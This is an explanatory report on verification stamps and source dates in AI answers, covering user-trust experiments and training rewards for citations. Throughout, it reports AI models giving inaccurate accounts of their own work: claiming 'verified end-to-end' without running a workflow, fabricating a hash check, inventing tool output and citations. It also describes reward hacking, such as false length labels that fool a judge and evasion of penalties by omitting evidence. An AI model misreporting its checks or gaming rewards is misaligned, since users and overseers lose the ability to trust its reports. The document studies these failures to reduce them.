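Some participants also relied on how a source looked instead of checking it. One was reassured because the references looked academic. Another found one quotation in the paper and then accepted the next two without checking. An assistant whose stamps are usually accurate could produce the same habit on a larger scale. Fewer checks are fine as long as the stamps stay accurate, but fewer people will notice when one is false.

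Excerpts help when the user can understand the source. For harder questions, an assistant can give reasons for and against its own answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (May 2026), using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants, in five groups of 25, had finished high school, so they could follow the arguments but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight AI answers, four of them right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Since half the answers were right, the published accuracy figures are enough to work out the last two columns.

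| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 |
| Explanation in favour | 75.0% | 58.4% | 16.6 |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 64.6% | 52.2% | 12.4 |
| Full text of the AI's reasoning | 76.0% | 55.2% | 20.8 |
| Explanations for and against ("dual") | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people told right answers from wrong ones equally well with the full reasoning and with dual explanations, so the figures don't quite support the paper's conclusion that only dual explanations improved this ability. The full reasoning mostly persuaded people to accept more right answers, while dual explanations also led them to reject more wrong ones. The dual format is therefore better when a wrong answer could cause harm, as with a drug dose.

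These results are tentative because the groups were small. Even if the roughly 200 judgements in each group were independent, the differences in the table would each have a margin of error of about 14 points, so chance could explain most of them.

A dual explanation for the permit could give the ministry's fee table as the reason to believe the 180 euro figure. The reason to doubt it would be that the figure was last checked eighteen months ago and the ministry often changes its fees in January. This would explain why the date matters, which users would have to work out themselves if they saw only a date stamp.

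### The missing experiment on dates

A limited search found no experiment that varied a verification date on AI answers, though one may exist. The experiments on links and labels support two opposite guesses about what a date would do. It might make every answer look a little better, as the unopened links did, or it might help people reject wrong answers, as Theta's links did, perhaps without a click, because the date itself would be the warning.

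An experiment could separate these possibilities by using facts that change at different rates. Suppose participants see answers about fees that change once a year on average and office addresses that change once in fifty years. The assistant checked half of each kind last week and half eighteen months ago. The researchers can use the constant-rate formula to set the share of answers that are still right.

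| | Checked last week | Checked 18 months ago |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | 98% | 22% |
| Addresses | Over 99% | 97% |

Someone who uses dates well will accept everything except the old fees. Someone who takes any date as a guarantee will accept the old fees too, and someone who distrusts every old date will needlessly reject the old addresses. If the four kinds of answer are equally common, someone who uses dates well accepts 93 percent of the right answers and 6 percent of the wrong ones, a gap of 87 points. Without dates, a cautious person could reject all fees, for a gap of 58 points. Dates could therefore add at most 29 points for someone who already knows that fees change often and addresses don't.

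The researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups. The first would see answers alone, the second answers with links, and the third answers with links and true verification dates. The fourth would see a false verification date, set to last week, on every answer. Everyone could open the source, which would take some time, and would earn money for each correct decision, so they would have to weigh the time against the benefit of checking, as people do in life. The date should appear next to the claim, since NHS users overlooked review dates near the footer.

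If acceptance rates are similar to those in the fee example, the experiment would need about 700 judgements of right answers and 700 of wrong ones in each group to detect a 10-point change in the gap, with a one-in-five risk of missing a real change of that size. About a fifth of the answers are wrong, so a participant who judges twelve will see two or three wrong ones. The experiment would therefore need at least 280 people per group, or about 1,100 in all, and more in practice because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

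A separate experiment should test the wording of the date label. Participants could see the same date after "checked on", "retrieved on" or "page updated on", then explain what they think happened that day. If most people take all three to mean that someone compared the claim with the source, a truthful retrieval date would mislead them almost as badly as a false "checked on" date.

Studying how people behave once they are used to stamps takes more than a single session. Researchers could have participants use an assistant with accurate stamps for several weeks and record how often they open the sources. In the last week, half of the participants would receive one false stamp on a claim that matters to them, and the researchers would count how many notice before acting on the claim.

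## Claude Mythos 5 and false claims of having checked

Users can seldom tell from an answer whether the assistant made the check it mentions, so a verification stamp that a model writes itself is only as reliable as the model's account of its own work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the safety report published with the models on 9 June, describes several cases in which the model gave a false account of its work. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version with extra safeguards, and at release only a small group of trusted partners had access to Mythos 5.

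### How Anthropic screened 886 sessions

Before the release, Anthropic's staff used a nearly final version of Mythos 5 for their daily research and engineering. The company then examined a sample of 886 of these sessions to show where the model fell short of a competent human researcher. It had Claude search the transcripts with two prompts, one for clear problems that seemed fixable and one for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make and that would surprise colleagues. Anthropic grouped the results into clusters and published an example from each. Three of the clusters concern claims made without evidence.

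| Cluster | Cases in 886 sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| States an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reports work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| Invents key details that it never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

The 1.8 percent is a share of all sessions, many of which may have contained no claim of verification. If the model said that it had verified something in 300 of them, 16 false claims would be 5.3 percent. The screening probably also missed some cases, because a false "verified" is hard to spot unless the work then fails. Claude may also have flagged some harmless sessions.

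In Anthropic's example from the largest cluster, the model made a broad claim after a narrow check. An engineer had launched a change to a live system and asked the model to watch for errors. After about six minutes, the model reported "No error movement at all so far". It had searched for only one type of error, while 77,000 errors accumulated under other names. It later estimated that 37,000 to 54,000 requests were affected, but the true figure was around a million. It also counted an alert as part of the incident, although the alert had gone off about three and a half minutes before the change went live. Another instance of Claude had supplied the alert's time, and the model repeated it without noticing the conflict.

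### "Verified end-to-end"

In the example from the cluster of 16, a user asked the model to rebuild a workflow that produces a revenue report. The model checked the code by testing whether the steps connected properly, simulating the lists of permitted actions and looking for mismatched data types. It was also supposed to run the workflow, but didn't. It then told the user that the work was "Verified end-to-end". The user ran the workflow straight away, and it failed.

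The checks the model listed had taken place, but "end-to-end" was false, because in software it means that someone ran the whole process from start to finish. An attentive engineer might have guessed that no run had happened yet, since the same message said that "the run should go through", but most readers would have stopped reading at "verified". A true report, such as "structure and permissions checked, not yet run", would have been just as short.

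An assistant could do the same with the permit fee. It might confirm that the ministry's link works and that the page has a fee table, then write "fee verified" without reading the row for this permit.

*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an essay about the system card, describes a case in which the model's check was out of date. The model had translated a set of safety test prompts into six languages, and it described the resulting code change as "verified by tonight's run". But it had changed the code again after that run, so the run had only tested an earlier version. Giving the exact time of the run would have exposed the error, because anyone could have compared it with the time of the last change. A time would not have helped with the revenue report, where the model could have truthfully dated its checks and still exaggerated what they covered.

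Claims that something doesn't exist are especially easy to exaggerate. In one transcript that Anthropic's monitoring flagged, Mythos 5 had to search a knowledge base exhaustively for a survey. It searched once, declared that there were no relevant papers and stopped, although it had 2.43 million tokens left for the task. If a permit applicant asks about exemptions and a model answers "there are none" after one search, the mistake could cost the applicant 180 euros. A stamp on such a claim needs to include both the date and the extent of the search.

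### A flaw that the model never tested

The example from the smallest cluster involves a new feature for storing customers' passwords and access keys. A user asked the model to look for bugs and help write them up. The model suspected that the system might pick the wrong key if two stores held keys with the same name. It opened a test session to check this but did nothing in it. It still wrote in its report that the choice of key was "indeterminate" and that one customer's requests could go out with another customer's credentials.

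Sixty turns later, the user asked whether there was any proof. The model checked the test session, found no events in it, and admitted that "indeterminate" implied an observation when "we never looked". Even if the flaw turned out to be real, the report would still be false about what the model had observed.

In routine monitoring of internal use, Anthropic found a case even closer to a false verification stamp. Software publishers often post a hash of each package so that users can confirm their download is intact. Mythos 5 searched the web for one of these hashes, couldn't find it, and made up the verification. According to Anthropic, security-relevant fabrications like this appeared in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. That figure can't be compared with the 1.8 percent from the session review, because it covers only security-relevant fabrications and is a share of completions,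 not sessions. A completion is a single output from the model, and a long session can contain hundreds of them.

Anthropic also tested whether models claim to have used tools they don't have. Each of 500 prompts asked the model to do something like run code or query a database, without giving it the means to do so. A model failed if it made up output and led the user to believe that the output came from a tool. Mythos 5 passed 87 percent of the time, inventing results for about 65 of the prompts. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, passed 95 percent of the time. Mythos 5 presumably invents results much less often in ordinary use, because Anthropic built the set from prompts on which a still older model had failed.

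Another test used transcripts of coding work that had clearly gone wrong, such as work with failing tests. The model received a transcript as if the work were its own and had to summarise it. Some requests included praise, such as "Looks like you did a great job!" Older Claude models failed to mention the problems more than half the time. Mythos 5 omitted them far less often, though slightly more often than Opus 4.8. The transcripts were unusually difficult because Anthropic had chosen ones in which the original model had misled the user.

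### Later models

The next model of this class, Claude Mythos 5.1, seems to have improved in this respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to falsely claim that it has completed a task. This finding comes from an automated audit in which another model tests it in simulated situations and a judge model scores its behaviour. In the version of this audit for Mythos 5, false completion claims included saying that work was "verified" when it wasn't.

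But Mythos 5.1 is also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When a developer's instructions tell it to assert something it knows to be false, it complies more often if it judges the falsehood fairly harmless. This is worrying for verification stamps because a company that wants its assistant to look reliable could instruct it to end every answer with "checked today", and a model may well consider a wrong date harmless. Anthropic's summary doesn't mention a test of this kind, so we can only guess whether Mythos 5.1 would comply.

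OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. The card's safety overview doesn't give a separate figure for false claims of checking, so it's unclear whether those became less common too.

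### Invented references

False accounts of checking also occur with other developers' models and outside software work. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) describe 28 failures of AI agents that their group built for climate and earth science. In one literature review, an agent cited 21 digital object identifiers (DOIs), the permanent codes that identify publications. Seven had never appeared in the agent's search results, and some of these contained formatting errors typical of text recalled from training.

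A DOI missing from the search results may still belong to a real and relevant paper if the model remembered it correctly. But a reader of a literature review will assume that the agent found each paper and looked at it, and it had done neither for these seven. Kuznetsov and colleagues collected incidents to illustrate what can go wrong and warn against inferring rates from them, so seven in 21 is not an error rate.

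Two other incidents in the same collection show that a false report need not start with the model. In one system, a software update broke the component that searched the literature. The system recorded each crash as an empty search, so the affected sessions reported "no relevant documents found" and answered without any literature. Even an honest model would have repeated that false statement. Nobody noticed until a later review of the logs found 28 identical errors. In another session, the data extraction failed and left an empty table, and the system wrote a fluent answer without telling the user that there was no data behind it, though it could and should have.

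### A checking tool that one model sometimes skipped

Mythos 5 worked on long, messy tasks, which makes it hard to tell why it skipped a check. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) reduces the situation to a small puzzle. The model gets a table of five candidates and has to name the only one that qualifies, or report that the table doesn't establish an answer. One relevant entry is missing. The instructions define a missing entry as "unknown", not "no", and forbid assumptions. They also give the entry's exact location and allow the model one tool call to look it up.

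Bronder ran 256 such puzzles twice each on two openly available models. Gemma 4 called the tool in all 512 of its first responses, and Qwen3-32B called it in 469. Of Qwen's other 43 responses, four hit the length limit and 39 were final answers without a lookup. In 33 of those 39, Qwen named a candidate and marked the answer as "established", although the missing entry could have changed it.

Whether Claude Mythos 5 skipped the check was largely a matter of chance. The 33 unsupported claims came from 31 puzzles, and 29 of those puzzles produced one in only one of their two runs. A developer who tried each puzzle once would therefore have missed the problem in nearly half of the 31.

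Bronder then went back to the exact point where each of the 33 claims had occurred and supplied a tool response. The possible responses were the same length and differed by one character.

| What the tool response contained | What the model did with its 33 claims |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the answer | Withdrew all 33 |
| Evidence for the answer | Kept all 33 |
| No information | Kept all 33 |

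The model used evidence when it had some, but another turn without evidence changed nothing. This fits the earlier point about rechecking a fee from memory, where software should fetch the ministry's page rather than ask the model to think again. Bronder didn't test a sceptical user, though, and users of Mythos 5 did get it to admit mistakes by asking. In the case of the untested flaw, the question made the model check the session record, so there too the model had new evidence.

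In an earlier run of 64 puzzles, Qwen made 21 unsupported claims, of which ten were wrong and eleven were right by luck. Scoring only the answers would have missed those eleven. Similarly, a false verification stamp on a fee looks sound when the fee happens to be correct.

The experiment covers two models on artificial puzzles, so it can't show how often assistants skip checks in real use. Every puzzle in Gemma's test had a missing entry, so its perfect record may reflect caution or just a habit of calling the tool. Qwen's claims were also milder than those of Mythos 5, because calling an answer "established" implies that there is enough evidence, but not that the model has run a test.

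### Lying, carelessness and partial checks

When an assistant gives a wrong fee marked "checked today", the claim may be a lie, a careless overstatement or a partial check described as complete. Suppose the assistant tried to open the ministry's fee page and the page didn't load. If it registers the failure and writes "checked today" anyway, it is lying. If it loses track of the failure and mistakes a remembered fee for one it has just read, it is being careless. If it opened a different page on the ministry's site, with last year's fees, and calls that "checked with the ministry", it has described a partial check as complete.

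These categories overlap, because a partial check can also lead to a lie if the model registered what it had left out. The tool record can usually establish what the model did. It shows that the revenue workflow never ran and that the test session for the password store was empty, but it can't show what the model registered.

A model's written reasoning sometimes helps distinguish a lie from a mistake. In one of Bronder's cases, Qwen noted that the missing entry could change the answer, then reasoned that since it couldn't confirm a "yes", it should count the entry as a "no". The instructions had ruled out this step. That looks more like bad reasoning than an attempt to deceive, because the model set out its mistake in full. If a model wrote "I haven't run this" in its reasoning just before writing "verified" in its answer, that would be strong evidence of a lie.

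The absence of such a sentence is weak evidence, and it may become weaker. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote there. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as denser and harder to follow than that of earlier models.

Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short plain-language descriptions. In one test, Mythos 5 received a placeholder instead of an image but still described the image in detail. As it did, the tool repeatedly described the model as fabricating. This is the best evidence in the card that the model can register that it is making something up without telling the user, but it is not conclusive. Anthropic warns that the tool can also make things up, and that its descriptions may reflect what the model associates with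 a situation rather than what it is reasoning about.

Another approach is to change the circumstances and see whether the false claims change too, since carelessness should not depend much on how an action looks to others. Anthropic gave several Claude models problems whose answers had leaked into the working environment, and recorded whether the models mentioned the leak in their final reports. They mentioned it less often when the instructions called using it "cheating", which suggests that they adjusted their reports to how the action would look. But Anthropic counted every session in which a model had seen the leak, and some models may have avoided using it because of that word, which would have left them less to mention. A cleaner test for verification stamps would be to tell the assistants of half the users that someone will compare every stamp with the tool record. If false stamps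 became rarer only in that half, and the assistants did no more checking than before, deception would be the more likely explanation.

If a model's errors in reporting its checks came only from forgetting, it should omit checks it made about as often as it claims checks it didn't make. If nearly all the errors make the work look more thorough than it was, forgetting can't fully explain them. That still wouldn't prove that the model lies, because training may have rewarded reports that sound finished.

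By these standards, the "Verified end-to-end" message described a partial check as complete, and the published excerpts don't show whether the model had noticed the missing run. The made-up hash verification is a stronger candidate for a lie, because the model had just searched for the hash and failed to find it. A model's later confession doesn't settle either case. It shows that the model could work out what had happened when asked, but not that it had done so when it made the claim.

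### The companies' written rules

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document describing how their models should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to meet the standards of a conscientious professional, which include being honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is in its conclusions, and its mistakes. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant not to mislead users by making false statements or deliberately withholding information that would change their understanding. It also asks the assistant to express uncertainty that should affect what the user does.

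An assistant that writes "checked today" without opening a source breaks the rules in either document if it recognizes that the statement is false. Anthropic's rule on reporting what the model did and didn't do also covers careless claims and partial checks. In its system card for Mythos 5, the company adds that Claude should report failures in its work even when the user doesn't ask about them.

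None of these rules covers the date of a check. An assistant that reads the ministry's page on 10 January 2025 and writes "I checked this on the ministry's website" has followed them all. The statement is still true when the user finds it in an old email eighteen months later, but the user can't tell from it how old the check is. Adding a rule about dates would not guarantee that models follow it. In one version of the instructions for its test with the leaked answers, Anthropic explicitly asked the models to report any leak they saw, and Mythos 5 still failed to do so in about a quarter of the sessions.

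## Training models to give accurate sources and dates

A written rule about honest reporting has little effect unless training makes the model follow it. Developers usually train a behaviour in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers have used both stages to teach models to cite sources, and one team has trained models to take dates into account. A model that writes verification stamps would need to do both and to report its own checks truthfully.

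In 2021 OpenAI trained WebGPT to search the web and cite pages, using human demonstrations and human comparisons of its answers. In 2022 DeepMind used similar comparisons to train GopherCite to back its answers with exact quotations. GopherCite could also decline to answer when its confidence was low.

### GenProve's labelled sources

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a model to name the source sentences behind each sentence of its answer and to label how it used them. There are three labels:

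- **Quotation:** the answer copies or closely paraphrases the source, as when "The permit costs 180 euros" repeats a line of the fee table.
- **Compression:** the answer summarises information from one or more source sentences, such as a page of opening hours reduced to "open on weekday mornings".
- **Inference:** the answer draws a conclusion that the sources support but don't state, such as 180 euros from a 150-euro fee and a 30-euro card charge.

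These labels would be useful in a verification stamp because a program can check a quotation, but not an inference, by comparing two strings of text.

The training data, ReFInE, started from a public collection of questions, source documents and long answers. GPT-4o proposed supporting sentences and labels for each sentence of an answer, and three annotators removed or corrected badly formed examples. Three experts then checked whether the cited sentences fully supported the answer and whether each label was right. The set has 12,540 examples for fine-tuning, 5,256 for reinforcement learning and 4,838 for testing. An average answer has about four annotated sentences with two source links each, and the most common label is quotation.

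Wei and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on these examples. They then used a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question and training favours those that score above the group's average. The reward had two terms,

*R* = α*R*(content) + β*R*(provenance),

where α and β set their relative weights. For the content term, a program matched each sentence of the answer to the closest sentence in the expert-checked reference answer and measured how much of the wording they shared. The provenance term worked in the other direction. For each reference sentence, the program found the closest sentence the model had written and compared their source links. With precision *P* (the share of the model's links that are in the reference) and recall *Q* (the share of the reference's links that the model gave),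 the score for that sentence is

F1 = 2*PQ*/(*P* + *Q*).

A link counts only if the document, the sentence and the label all match. Suppose the reference links the 180 euros to the application fee and the card charge, both as inference. A model that gets the first link right but labels the second "compression" has a precision and recall of 0.5, so its F1 is also 0.5. The program averages over the reference sentences, so the model also loses credit for every sentence it leaves without a source.

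The table shows provenance scores out of 100, and ratings of overall quality from a judge model on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Model | Provenance F1 | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.9 | 2.23 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 32.5 | 2.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 | 2.57 |
| GLM-4.5, the best of 14 untrained baselines | 44.6 | 2.63 |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning only | 50.5 | 2.62 |
| GenProve (fine-tuning and both rewards) | 51.2 | 3.14 |
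| GenProve without the content reward | 60.3 | 2.71 |
| GenProve without the provenance reward | 24.7 | 2.20 |

Fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement in provenance. Reinforcement learning added less than a point, though it considerably raised the judge's ratings, which closely tracked human ratings across models. The comparison with GPT-5 and the other baselines favours GenProve, because those models only received instructions and had not been trained on this data set's labels. The scoring also gives no credit for citing a different sentence with the same information. When Wei and colleagues counted only whether GenProve cited the right documents, its F1 rose to 92.4, so most of its remaining errors concern the exact sentence or the label. Most models did much worse on inference than on quotation.

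The last two rows show that a developer has to choose how much answer quality to give up for accurate sources. The model cited sources best when trained with only the provenance reward, but its answers were worse. When it was trained with only the content reward, its provenance score fell to about half its level after fine-tuning. That second run may have gone wrong, though, because its answers also became much less similar to the references, and the content reward was supposed to make them more similar.

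GenProve receives its documents along with the question, so it never learns to search, and its links don't include dates. Its reward also depends on reference answers that experts have checked. For a question about a permit fee, someone would have to update the reference answer whenever the ministry changed the fee.

### Rewards for citing pages the model found

Search agents need a reward that works on pages nobody selected in advance. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can earn it by guessing or by ignoring half of the question. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, therefore had a model split each training question into single facts. A fact counts as established if the agent names the people or things involved, the pages it cites fully support the fact, and other supported facts connect it to the final answer. The reward is

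*R* = 0.7*A* + 0.3*AS*,

where *A* is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *S* is the share of facts established, divided by the highest share in the group. A correct answer without any support earns 0.7, while a wrong answer earns nothing however many good sources it has. The program reads at most 20 cited addresses, because an agent could otherwise raise its score by citing every page it saw.

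On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the larger of two models scored 24.8 percent with this reward and 18.9 percent when trained only on final answers. With half as much room for text, it scored 17.9 and 16.0 percent. Requiring sources evidently didn't make these agents worse at finding answers. But BrowseComp scores only the answers, so these figures don't measure how many of the citations were correct.

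Long reports are harder to score because they have no single correct answer. In *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), a second model wrote new scoring criteria throughout training, after comparing the trained model's answers with what the searches had found. It could also add criteria against tricks, such as copying whole passages from a source to raise citation precision. On a test of scientific literature reviews that includes citation quality, the trained model scored 72.3 after fine-tuning and 88.3 after reinforcement learning. The reward combined several terms, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the citation reward.

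Small details of a reward can leave large loopholes. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) gives 5 points for a correct citation, deducts 5 for a wrong one, and deducts 10 for a citation number that matches none of the supplied passages. Under the first two terms alone, a citation that is correct with probability *q* earns an expected 5*q* − 5(1 − *q*) points. Citing therefore raises the expected score whenever *q* is above one half, which is a low standard for a source attached to a drug dose.

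The citation reward in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) is 60 percent support and 40 percent format, so well-formatted citations can earn points even if they support nothing. Its judge may also rate a sentence "fully supported" when the source contains most of the information, so a sentence with the right office and form but the wrong fee could pass. *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025) closes one of these gaps by scoring in stages. A citation earns credit for naming the correct law only if it has the right format and refers to a law that the model received.

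An agent can also cite a real page that it never opened. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *HERALD* that an existing reward with a small penalty for this still sometimes scored such an answer at least as high as the honest version. A larger penalty fixed the problem in their tests of the reward. But when they trained a model with the larger penalty, citation precision rose by only about two points, and the model cited unopened pages as often as before. The penalty applied in 18 of 58,368 training runs, which gave the model little to learn from. Developers who want to train away false stamps may likewise need tasks where they are likely to occur, such as one with a fee page that fails to load.

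### TimeSPEC: when could anyone have known this?

The closest work on dates comes from people who test forecasting. They ask a model to predict an event that has already happened, using only information from before a given date. This date is part of the question and is separate from the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model may have learned the outcome in training. A forecast that uses that knowledge doesn't measure the model's ability to forecast.

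Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, built a system called TimeSPEC that removes such knowledge while the model is answering. It doesn't train the model. It works in five steps:

1. The model searches the web with a date filter and drafts a forecast with its reasons.
2. A second model splits the reasons into single claims and sorts them into nine types. Definitions and stable facts are safe, while the outcome itself and its consequences always come too late. The other five types need a date.
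3. For those five, a model judges whether the date given in the draft is plausible. If it isn't, or if the date is missing, the software searches for the earliest reliable public report. It treats a vague date such as "2023" as 31 December 2023.
4. If any claim is later than the cutoff, the forecasting model writes a new draft, and its claims go through the same check.
5. The model makes its final forecast from the claims that passed.

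If *K*(*t*) is everything publicly known by time *t*, the date of a claim *c* is the earliest *t* at which *K*(*t*) contains or implies *c*. The claim is too late if that date falls after the cutoff.

One test question asked whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla, using only evidence from before 1 September 2018. The model's draft included three claims about his settlement with the US financial regulator and dated them to late August. The check corrected all three dates to 29 September. The model had put earlier dates on evidence from after the cutoff, and a model under pressure to give recent verification dates could similarly put later dates on old evidence.

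Zhang and colleagues tested TimeSPEC on 1,942 questions whose outcomes the models could have learned in training. They weighted each claim by its influence on the forecast. With date-filtered search alone, 13.1 percent of the influential evidence came from after the cutoff date for Qwen3.5-35B, and 4.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. TimeSPEC reduced this to 1.8 and 0.8 percent, and forecast scores fell by 1.5 and 0.3 points out of 100. The search filter missed this evidence partly because publishers edit pages after the date they display.

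### TEMPO: training a model to respect a cutoff

TimeSPEC has to repeat its checks for every answer. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, instead trained models to avoid late evidence themselves. Each answer lists its evidence with a source date for every item, and a separate model corrects implausible dates. During training, the model writes 12 answers to each question. If even one of the 12 contains a late claim, all of them enter "leakage mode", where the reward for an answer with *n* late claims is, apart from small bonuses,

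*r* = exp(−0.5*n*).

An answer with no late claims scores 1, one late claim lowers the score to 0.61, and two lower it to 0.37. The model receives a reward for accurate forecasts only when all 12 answers in a group are free of late claims, so it can't make up for a late claim with a better forecast, as it could if the reward added the two scores. If each answer has a 5 percent chance of containing a late claim, 54 percent of groups have none (0.95¹²). If the chance is 1 percent, 89 percent have none.

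Zhang and Stadie trained two Qwen models to rank stocks, estimate athletes' salaries and predict court decisions. With only an instruction to respect the cutoff, between 2.1 and 12.7 percent of the models' dated claims postdated it. Training reduced this to between 0.6 and 3.7 percent. TimeSPEC did better in five of the six comparisons, but it needs several model calls and web searches per answer, while a trained model answers in one pass.

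Parts of this work could apply to verification dates. TimeSPEC's sorting resembles the selective norm, under which the boiling point of water needs no stamp. Its earliest public date for a claim can also be used to catch some impossible stamps. If the ministry first announced the 210-euro fee in May 2026, the stamp "210 euros, checked on 10 January 2025" must be false. TEMPO shows that a model can learn to apply a date that changes from question to question, and its two-stage reward would suit stamps. A developer could count the stamps that don't match the tool record and reward helpfulness only once a whole group of answers has no mismatched stamps.

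But both systems determine when a fact became public, not when the assistant checked it. The 180-euro fee became public in 2023, so it will pass TimeSPEC's test for any later cutoff, even after the ministry raises the fee. A web search can't show whether an assistant checked the page this morning, so the reward would have to use the assistant's own tool record.

### Why human ratings can teach false stamps

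Developers also train models on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the assistant learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If one answer ends with "checked today" and raters don't verify the claim, they will probably prefer that answer, just as readers slightly more often trust answers that come with links. The assistant then gets the same reward whether or not it checked.

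Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of this in open models with 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. Some of the questions had no correct citation. The fabrication rate was 4.8 percent in base models, before any instruction training, and 56.7 percent in later versions of the same models. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in the later versions but not in the three base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. Asking for a longer answer had a much smaller effect.

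Naboulsi also trained a preference model on surface features alone, such as the number of citations, without information on whether the cited works existed. It preferred the later versions' output 86 percent of the time, mainly because that output had more citations, and a rater who counted sources without opening them would make the same choice.

Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", which seems right. Naboulsi expected that if models fabricate because fabrication earns rewards, the increase would be largest where the pressure to fabricate was greatest, and it wasn't. The later versions may also just follow instructions more closely, and produce citations because someone asked for them. To show that the reward is the cause, researchers have to change the reward during training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B and legal questions, using a score that counted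 citations, legal jargon and words but ignored correctness. This score rewards a made-up citation as much as a real one, but it is cruder than most human ratings.

Suppose a false stamp earns the model an extra reward *g* because raters like it. A checker catches it with probability *p*, and the model then loses *c*. The false stamp adds *g* − *pc* to the model's reward on average, so checking removes the incentive only if *pc* is at least *g*.

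If *g* is 0.2 and *c* is 2 (invented numbers), a false stamp stops being advantageous once *p* exceeds 10 percent. If the checker catches 60 percent of the false stamps it examines, it must examine at least 17 percent of all stamps (0.10 / 0.60). Some false stamps, such as those that overstate what a real check covered, are harder to catch. If the checker catches only 20 percent of these, it must examine half of all stamps. With human ratings alone, *p* is close to zero, so false stamps are nearly always advantageous.

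### Why punishing false stamps isn't enough

A model can avoid every penalty for false stamps by never writing a stamp. TEMPO describes a similar problem. Its first reward combined late claims and forecast accuracy in one score, and within 50 training steps the share of listed evidence that the model cited in its reasoning fell from 88 to 53 percent. The model had learned to invent vague evidence with safe dates and to list fewer citable items. In a later version, the number of items per answer fell from 7–9 to 3–5. TEMPO also treats undated claims as harmless, so a model can avoid the penalty by omitting dates.

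The final version multiplies the forecasting reward by the number of evidence items divided by eight, capped at 1. An answer with four items therefore loses half its reward. After this and a few other changes, the amount of evidence stayed close to what the models had produced before training.

Extending the invented example shows why a reward for coverage helps. Suppose a real check lowers the model's reward by 0.3, because the developer also rewards fast answers with few searches. The checker examines a quarter of all stamps and catches 60 percent of the false ones it examines, so *p* is 15 percent. In the last column, the model also earns 0.8 for each examined stamp that passes, and true stamps always pass.

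| What the model does | Average reward with a penalty only | With a reward for stamps that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the claim and stamps it | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Leaves out the stamp | 0 | 0 |
| Stamps the claim without checking | −0.10 | −0.02 |

With only the penalty, the model does best by leaving out the stamp. With the added reward, it does best by doing a real check, and a false stamp is still worse than no stamp. The developer must give this reward only for stamps that the checker has examined. If the model got an extra 0.2 for every stamp, whether or not the checker had examined it, it would get as much for a false stamp as for a true one.

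Coverage also has to be measured against a list of claims that need a source and date, and the model being trained shouldn't write that list. Otherwise it could raise its coverage by leaving out a claim that needs them, such as a fee, or by adding them to one that doesn't, such as the boiling point of water. GenProve avoids the first problem because its reward is calculated over the sentences of the reference answer.

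Sometimes a ministry's page won't load, so the model can't truthfully give a verification date. It should then get a partial reward for writing "from memory, not checked", less than for a confirmed date but more than for not saying whether it checked. Without that partial reward, training would teach the model to hide the failure.

### Training models to admit shortcuts

A developer can also ask the model afterwards whether it made the check. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a "confession" after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed them, and any points of doubt. A separate reward model scores only the confession's honesty and completeness, and this score does not affect the main answer's reward. A model that wrote "checked today" without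 opening a page would therefore keep its reward for the main answer and could get more for admitting the false claim in its confession.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. The model would have failed to confess about 9 percent of its violations if it had misbehaved in half of the cases, and 22 percent if it had misbehaved in a fifth.

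OpenAI also trained a model to write sentences of exact lengths, using a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to print "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words, and the judge increasingly accepted these false labels. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

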